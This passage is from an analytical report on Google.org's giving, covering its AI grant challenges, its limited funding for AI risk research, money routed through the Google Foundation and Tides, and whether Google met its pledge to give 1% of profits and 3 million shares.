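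A month later Google.org opened the much larger AI for Science challenge. It planned to give $30 million but gave $36 million to 17 organisations, an average of about $2.1 million each. More than 3,000 had applied, according to ITWeb's *UCT gets R26m Google grant for AI drug research* (2026), so fewer than one in 170 succeeded. *Meet the Google.org Impact Challenge*, Google.org's list of winners, includes nine projects on health and eight on climate and the environment. Nearly all the winners are universities or research institutes.

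One such grant supports a $1.6 million project at the University of Cape Town. Genes affect how the body breaks down drugs, but doctors in Africa rely on prescribing guidelines based largely on data from European and East Asian populations. The team will catalogue variation in more than 50 of these genes and use AI to predict which variants matter most. It will then test the strongest predictions in the laboratory, starting with treatments for tuberculosis, HIV and malaria. The university says it will make the software, models and data openly available.

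The other challenge of 2026 offered $30 million for AI in public services. Google.org lists 15 winners, including Code for America, which wants to speed up free tax filing for poor households, and TOJIL, which is working on case backlogs with prosecutors in Oaxaca, Mexico. Proposals had to use generative AI or AI agents, and finalists had to prove that a government body supported their project.

In *Google.org Impact Challenge: AI for Government Innovation*, Google described several of its products that might suit applicants and offered up to $200,000 in cloud credit, though it did not require them to use its products. Governments are also potential customers for those products. This programme fits the "business priorities" in the job advertisement more easily than any of the others.

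### Research on AI's risks

Google.org has no programme for AI safety in the narrow sense of research on how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm or escaping human control. It also gives no figure for spending on such work. Two programmes come closest.

The Digital Futures Fund has committed over $35 million since 2023 to think tanks and universities that study AI's effects. This includes $15 million that Google.org added in April 2026 for grantees such as the Urban Institute and the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The new round has three themes: work and the economy, the infrastructure and energy needed for "AI leadership", and security and governance. Only the last deals directly with risk, and part of it is about using AI to protect institutions.

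In 2024, Google.org also announced $40 million for academic research on responsible AI, a term that usually covers fairness and privacy as well as safety. It did not say in the announcement how much would go to each.

The academic research awards include a category called "AI for Privacy, Safety, and Security", which funds researchers who use advanced AI models to make people safer online. This is different from research on making AI itself safe. Among the science winners, a Berkeley team will study how medical AI models reach their predictions in order to find signs of disease.

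The two programmes total $75 million, about a fifth of the AI money in the table. Funding for AI safety is at most that amount, and probably only a small part of it.

### "A better face on A.I."

Leslie Lenkowsky, an emeritus professor of philanthropic studies at Indiana University, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in January 2024 that this kind of giving helps nonprofits but may also "put a better face on A.I." when many people are worried about it. He suggested that Google could use its grants to show that the fears are misplaced.

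Johnson favored the focus partly because Google.org had gone in many directions over 20 years, and she thought it would achieve more with a few areas that suited the company. She also thinks AI is especially useful to small nonprofits, whose staff do several jobs at once and can save time on tasks such as marketing. She told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that users should assume a chatbot's answer is "not right" until they have checked it, and that she couldn't imagine doing without nonprofits on the ground.

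Her first argument supports having a focus, but that focus could equally be malaria or literacy. The case for AI in particular depends on results, and the evidence for these is thin. Google.org reports that AI cuts the time its grantees need to reach their goals by over two thirds, and their costs by half, but these figures are averages of what grantees reported. In its survey of more than 9,000 nonprofits, 88% of those using generative AI said it had made them more productive, but that group would not include organisations that had tried it and given up.

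Lenkowsky's suspicion is hard to test because it concerns motives, and a grant can both improve Google's image and pay for good science. But the *Impact Report 2025* reads like promotion where it can be checked against other evidence. It presents CottonAce, the cotton-pest app, as a success and leaves out Wadhwani AI's less encouraging 2021 trial, as Google's earlier announcement did.

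## How much Google gives, by what routes, and how it compares with profits (2004 to 2026)

Google reports that Google.org and the company's employees gave nearly $6 billion between 2004 and 2024. Excluding employees' donations and the company match, the total is about $3.5 billion, or $175 million a year. That is roughly 0.65% of the company's profits over the same period. Some of the money went through other charities, which makes it hard for outsiders to trace.

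### The foundation and the Tides fund

Google has paid nonprofits directly from the company's budget, through the Google Foundation, and through a donor-advised fund at another charity. It has sometimes sent the same money through two of these routes.

The foundation stayed important for much longer than the 2005 plan implied. It awarded only $1.3 million in 2009, but in 2016 it made more than $79 million in grants, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that cites the foundation's tax return. Google.org gave roughly $100 million that year, so most of its grant money probably passed through the foundation. A $90 million endowment could not have supported grants on that scale for long, so Google had probably put in more money, although Sandberg wrote in 2005 that it did not expect to.

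The foundation was a separate legal body, but the same people ran it. Fuller was its president in 2016, and Page and Brin were two of its six directors. An older Google page, quoted in SourceWatch's *Google Foundation*, described the foundation as managed by Google.org and as one of Google.org's sources of funds.

InfluenceWatch also repeats a claim that the foundation has received 1% of Google's net profits since 2004. This is doubtful, because 1% of the 2016 profit of Alphabet, Google's parent company, was about $195 million, more than twice what the foundation gave away that year.

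About three quarters of the foundation's 2016 grants, $59 million, went to the Tides Foundation, a San Francisco charity that runs donor-advised funds. Google had already worked with Tides for years. In February 2010 the Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, announced its first grant from Google, for $2 million. The money came from the "Google Inc. Charitable Giving Fund of Tides Foundation", according to the press release *Wikimedia Foundation announces $2 million grant from Google* (Gardner, 2009), which bears the wrong year.

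Google has kept up the arrangement. Winners of some Impact Challenges sign an agreement to receive money from either Google or Tides, which Google calls its grant administration partner. In 2023 Tides also supported Google's $20 million fund for cybersecurity clinics at American universities. There is no public figure for how much of Google.org's money has reached grantees through Tides since 2016.

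As with any donor-advised fund, Tides has the final legal say over this money, and Google tells applicants so. In practice, Tides probably overrules Google very rarely. Tides also runs funds that pool money from several donors. It says in *Corporate Giving* that it intends to follow the advice of those funds' committees, but may reject advice that breaks the law or doesn't fit its mission.

According to Google's *Information for Donors*, donations people make through Google's products go to another charity, For Good (formerly Network for Good), which has "exclusive legal control" over the money and passes it on according to Google's recommendations. These donations come from users, so they should not count as Google's giving. Google describes the $6 billion as coming from Google.org and employees, which suggests that the total excludes user donations.

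### What the public can see

A private foundation has to list its grants in a public tax return, which is how the $59 million for Tides came to light. Tides has to list its larger grants too, but not the donor behind each one. The table of grants in its 2019 return, which Siviq reproduces, shows the recipient, purpose and amount. One entry is $6.95 million for DonorsChoose, a charity that pays for classroom projects. Google has given DonorsChoose more than $20 million over the years, according to Inside Philanthropy, so some of the $6.95 million may have been Google's, but the return doesn't show whether it was.

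Tides is also so large that even a big donor's gifts would be hard to detect in its totals. In 2024 it received $343.8 million in contributions and paid out $442.5 million in grants, according to its tax return (Tides Foundation, 2025). If Google now pays Tides directly rather than through its own foundation, Google does not have to disclose even the total it gives Tides each year.

Google does not have to publish its direct grants either. It does publish a yearly list of organisations that receive money from its US government affairs and public policy team. Google keeps that list separate from Google.org's grants, though some organisations, such as Georgia Tech, receive both kinds of money.

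The foundation may no longer exist. Premier Alts' *Google Foundation*, an undated entry in an investor database, states that it "was Dissolved last year". No known official record confirms this. IRS rules require a foundation that dissolves to file a return marked as final and attach a statement about the closure, so such a return would confirm the dissolution. If the foundation has closed, Google.org has lost the only part of its structure that had to make its grants public.

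### Taking the $6 billion apart

The $6 billion almost certainly includes employees' giving. The *Impact Report 2025* attributes the total to "Google.org and Googlers", and separately puts employees' donations with company match at nearly $2.5 billion. It doesn't say outright that the total includes this sum, but employees provide no other funding that could explain why they are credited with part of the total.

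Subtracting the $2.5 billion leaves about $3.5 billion. This understates what the company paid, because the match is Google's money even though employees choose the causes. Google does not publish the size of the match. If Google matched every dollar employees gave, the match would be $1.25 billion and the company's total $4.75 billion.

The actual match may be smaller, because Google at one time capped it at $6,000 per employee, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. Google also gave $50 for every five hours an employee volunteered. At that rate, the 3.8 million hours of ordinary volunteering in the report would have added only $38 million.

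Google.org explains less than half of the remaining $3.5 billion:

- more than $900 million went to academic research;
- $310 million went to winners of 46 Impact Challenges;
- nearly $200 million went to crisis support.

These add up to about $1.4 billion, though some of the money may be counted more than once. Google.org also reports over $265 million for AI projects, but that certainly overlaps with the Impact Challenges. The challenges account for only about 9% of the $3.5 billion, so Google.org chose most of its grantees without an open competition.

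Sources disagree on the period the total covers. The Chronicle of Philanthropy wrote in September 2024 that Google.org and employees had given $6 billion "in the last 10 years alone". Google (2025) dates the total from 2004, and the method notes in the *Impact Report 2025* describe funding records for 2004 to 2024. Google's dates are the better guide because the figure is its own. The choice of period changes the annual average, which would be $350 million if the $3.5 billion were spread over ten years.

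Annual giving rose greatly over the period covered by the $175 million average. Google.org had spent only about $100 million by 2010. Without that sum and the academic awards, the average for 2011 to 2024 is about $180 million a year, close to the $200 million a year commonly cited for the later part of Fuller's presidency.

An older total is harder to reconcile with the $6 billion. By early 2024, Google.org had given more than $2 billion since 2017, including employees' contributions. If the exact figure was close to $2 billion, nearly $4 billion of the new total must come from 2024 and the years before 2017, when Google.org was smaller. The academic awards explain part of the gap, but Google has probably also widened what it counts in other ways. The missing tally for Google.org's early years adds to the uncertainty.

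### Free products and staff time

Google reports the $18 billion of product donations separately from the $6 billion. The product donations include Ad Grants, which gives nonprofits free search advertising, and free or discounted software such as Google Workspace. More than 300,000 nonprofits use these products.

The *Impact Report 2025* does not explain how Google arrived at $18 billion. Google probably used the price a paying customer would have been charged. Nonprofit Quarterly described an earlier total for free advertising as "the equivalent of $625 million", which suggests the same method. The ads have brought nonprofits 14 billion website visits, so even if all $18 billion were advertising, each visit would be worth about $1.29, which is a believable price for a click on a search ad.

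But price is a poor measure of what Google gave up. If a charity's ad fills a space that no paying advertiser wanted, it costs Google almost nothing. Another copy of a word processor also costs very little to provide, apart from storage and support. The products can also be worth less to a charity than their price. A small food bank that receives $10,000 of advertising might have preferred $2,000 in cash. Many nonprofits depend on these products, but adding $18 billion to the cash would be misleading.

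Staff time is closer to a cash gift, at least when employees work on a project during paid hours. The 4.4 million hours include more than 500,000 from Google.org Fellows. Google gives no dollar value for the hours, but they would be worth about $154 million at $35 an hour, a reasonable rate for general volunteering, or $660 million at $150 an hour, a plausible rate for an experienced engineer. The true value is probably nearer the lower figure, because most of the hours were ordinary volunteering.

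### One per cent of profits

Google's giving has grown much more slowly than its profits. The table uses net income (profit after tax) from Alphabet's annual reports. Google has not published a newer yearly figure for Google.org's grants than $200 million, so the last two rows use that figure on the assumption that it has not changed.

| Year | Net income | 1% of net income | Google.org's yearly giving | Giving as a share of net income |
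|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $19.5 billion | $195 million | about $100 million | 0.51% |
| 2023 | $73.8 billion | $738 million | about $200 million | 0.27% |
| 2024 | $100.1 billion | $1.0 billion | $200 million, if unchanged | 0.20% |
| 2025 | $132.2 billion | $1.3 billion | $200 million, if unchanged | 0.15% |

Google.org may well give more than $200 million now, especially since it took over the academic awards. But it would have needed to give more than six times $200 million to reach 1% of profits in 2025.

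Grants on this scale would also fall below the 1% floor for charitable deductions that applies from 2026, so Google could not deduct them unless its taxable income is far below its reported profit.

Google's grants were about half as large a share of its profits in 2023 as in 2016. Fast profit growth doesn't explain a drop over that many years. A company whose profits rise by a third in a year can't easily raise its grants as fast without wasting some of the money, but that could excuse a delay of only a year or two.

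### Did Google keep the pledge?

The founders worded the pledge so loosely that the answer depends on what counts as giving, and on whether the shares count at all.

Google and Alphabet earned about $540 billion in net income from 2004 to 2024, so 1% of profits comes to $5.4 billion.

| What counts as giving | Total through 2024 | Share of net income |
|---|---|---|
| Google.org's own funding | about $3.5 billion | 0.65% |
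| The same, plus a full company match | about $4.75 billion | 0.88% |
| The same, plus employees' own donations | nearly $6 billion | 1.1% |
| The same, plus product donations | nearly $24 billion | 4.4% |

If only the company's cash counts, Google fell short of 1% by between $650 million and $1.9 billion. It passes 1% only if the total includes its employees' own money or free products.

Google can defend a wider count, because the pledge included employee time and did not specify cash. Free products could also count as a share of profits "in some form", though their price overstates what they cost Google. If they cost Google a tenth of the $18 billion, the total would be $5.3 billion to $6.6 billion, close to 1% of profits. Employees' own donations are the hardest item to justify including, because that money was not Google's.

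The 3 million shares in the 20-year plan of 2005 are a much larger commitment. Google issued one new share for each existing one in 2014, and Alphabet split its stock 20 for 1 in 2022, so those shares would now be 120 million, or about 1% of the company. They would have been worth almost $20 billion in 2024, when The Chronicle of Philanthropy put Alphabet's market value at about $2 trillion, and about $37 billion at the end of 2025, when the share price was a little above $310.

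Holding Google to the full $37 billion would be unfair, because the plan let it hand over shares gradually, when they were cheaper. If it had given an equal number each year from 2006 to 2025, the shares would have been worth roughly $7 billion in total when given. Google could also have counted cash in place of shares, as Sandberg did with the first $265 million. At the 2005 share price of about $300, that equaled some 880,000 shares, or 29% of the 3 million.

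Even on these more lenient terms, Google would have owed about $7 billion for the shares on top of the $5.4 billion from profits. Its cash giving comes to well under half of that total. If product donations are counted at their full stated value, Google gave almost twice what it would have owed. The 20 years ended in October 2025, and the *Impact Report 2025* does not account for the 3 million shares.
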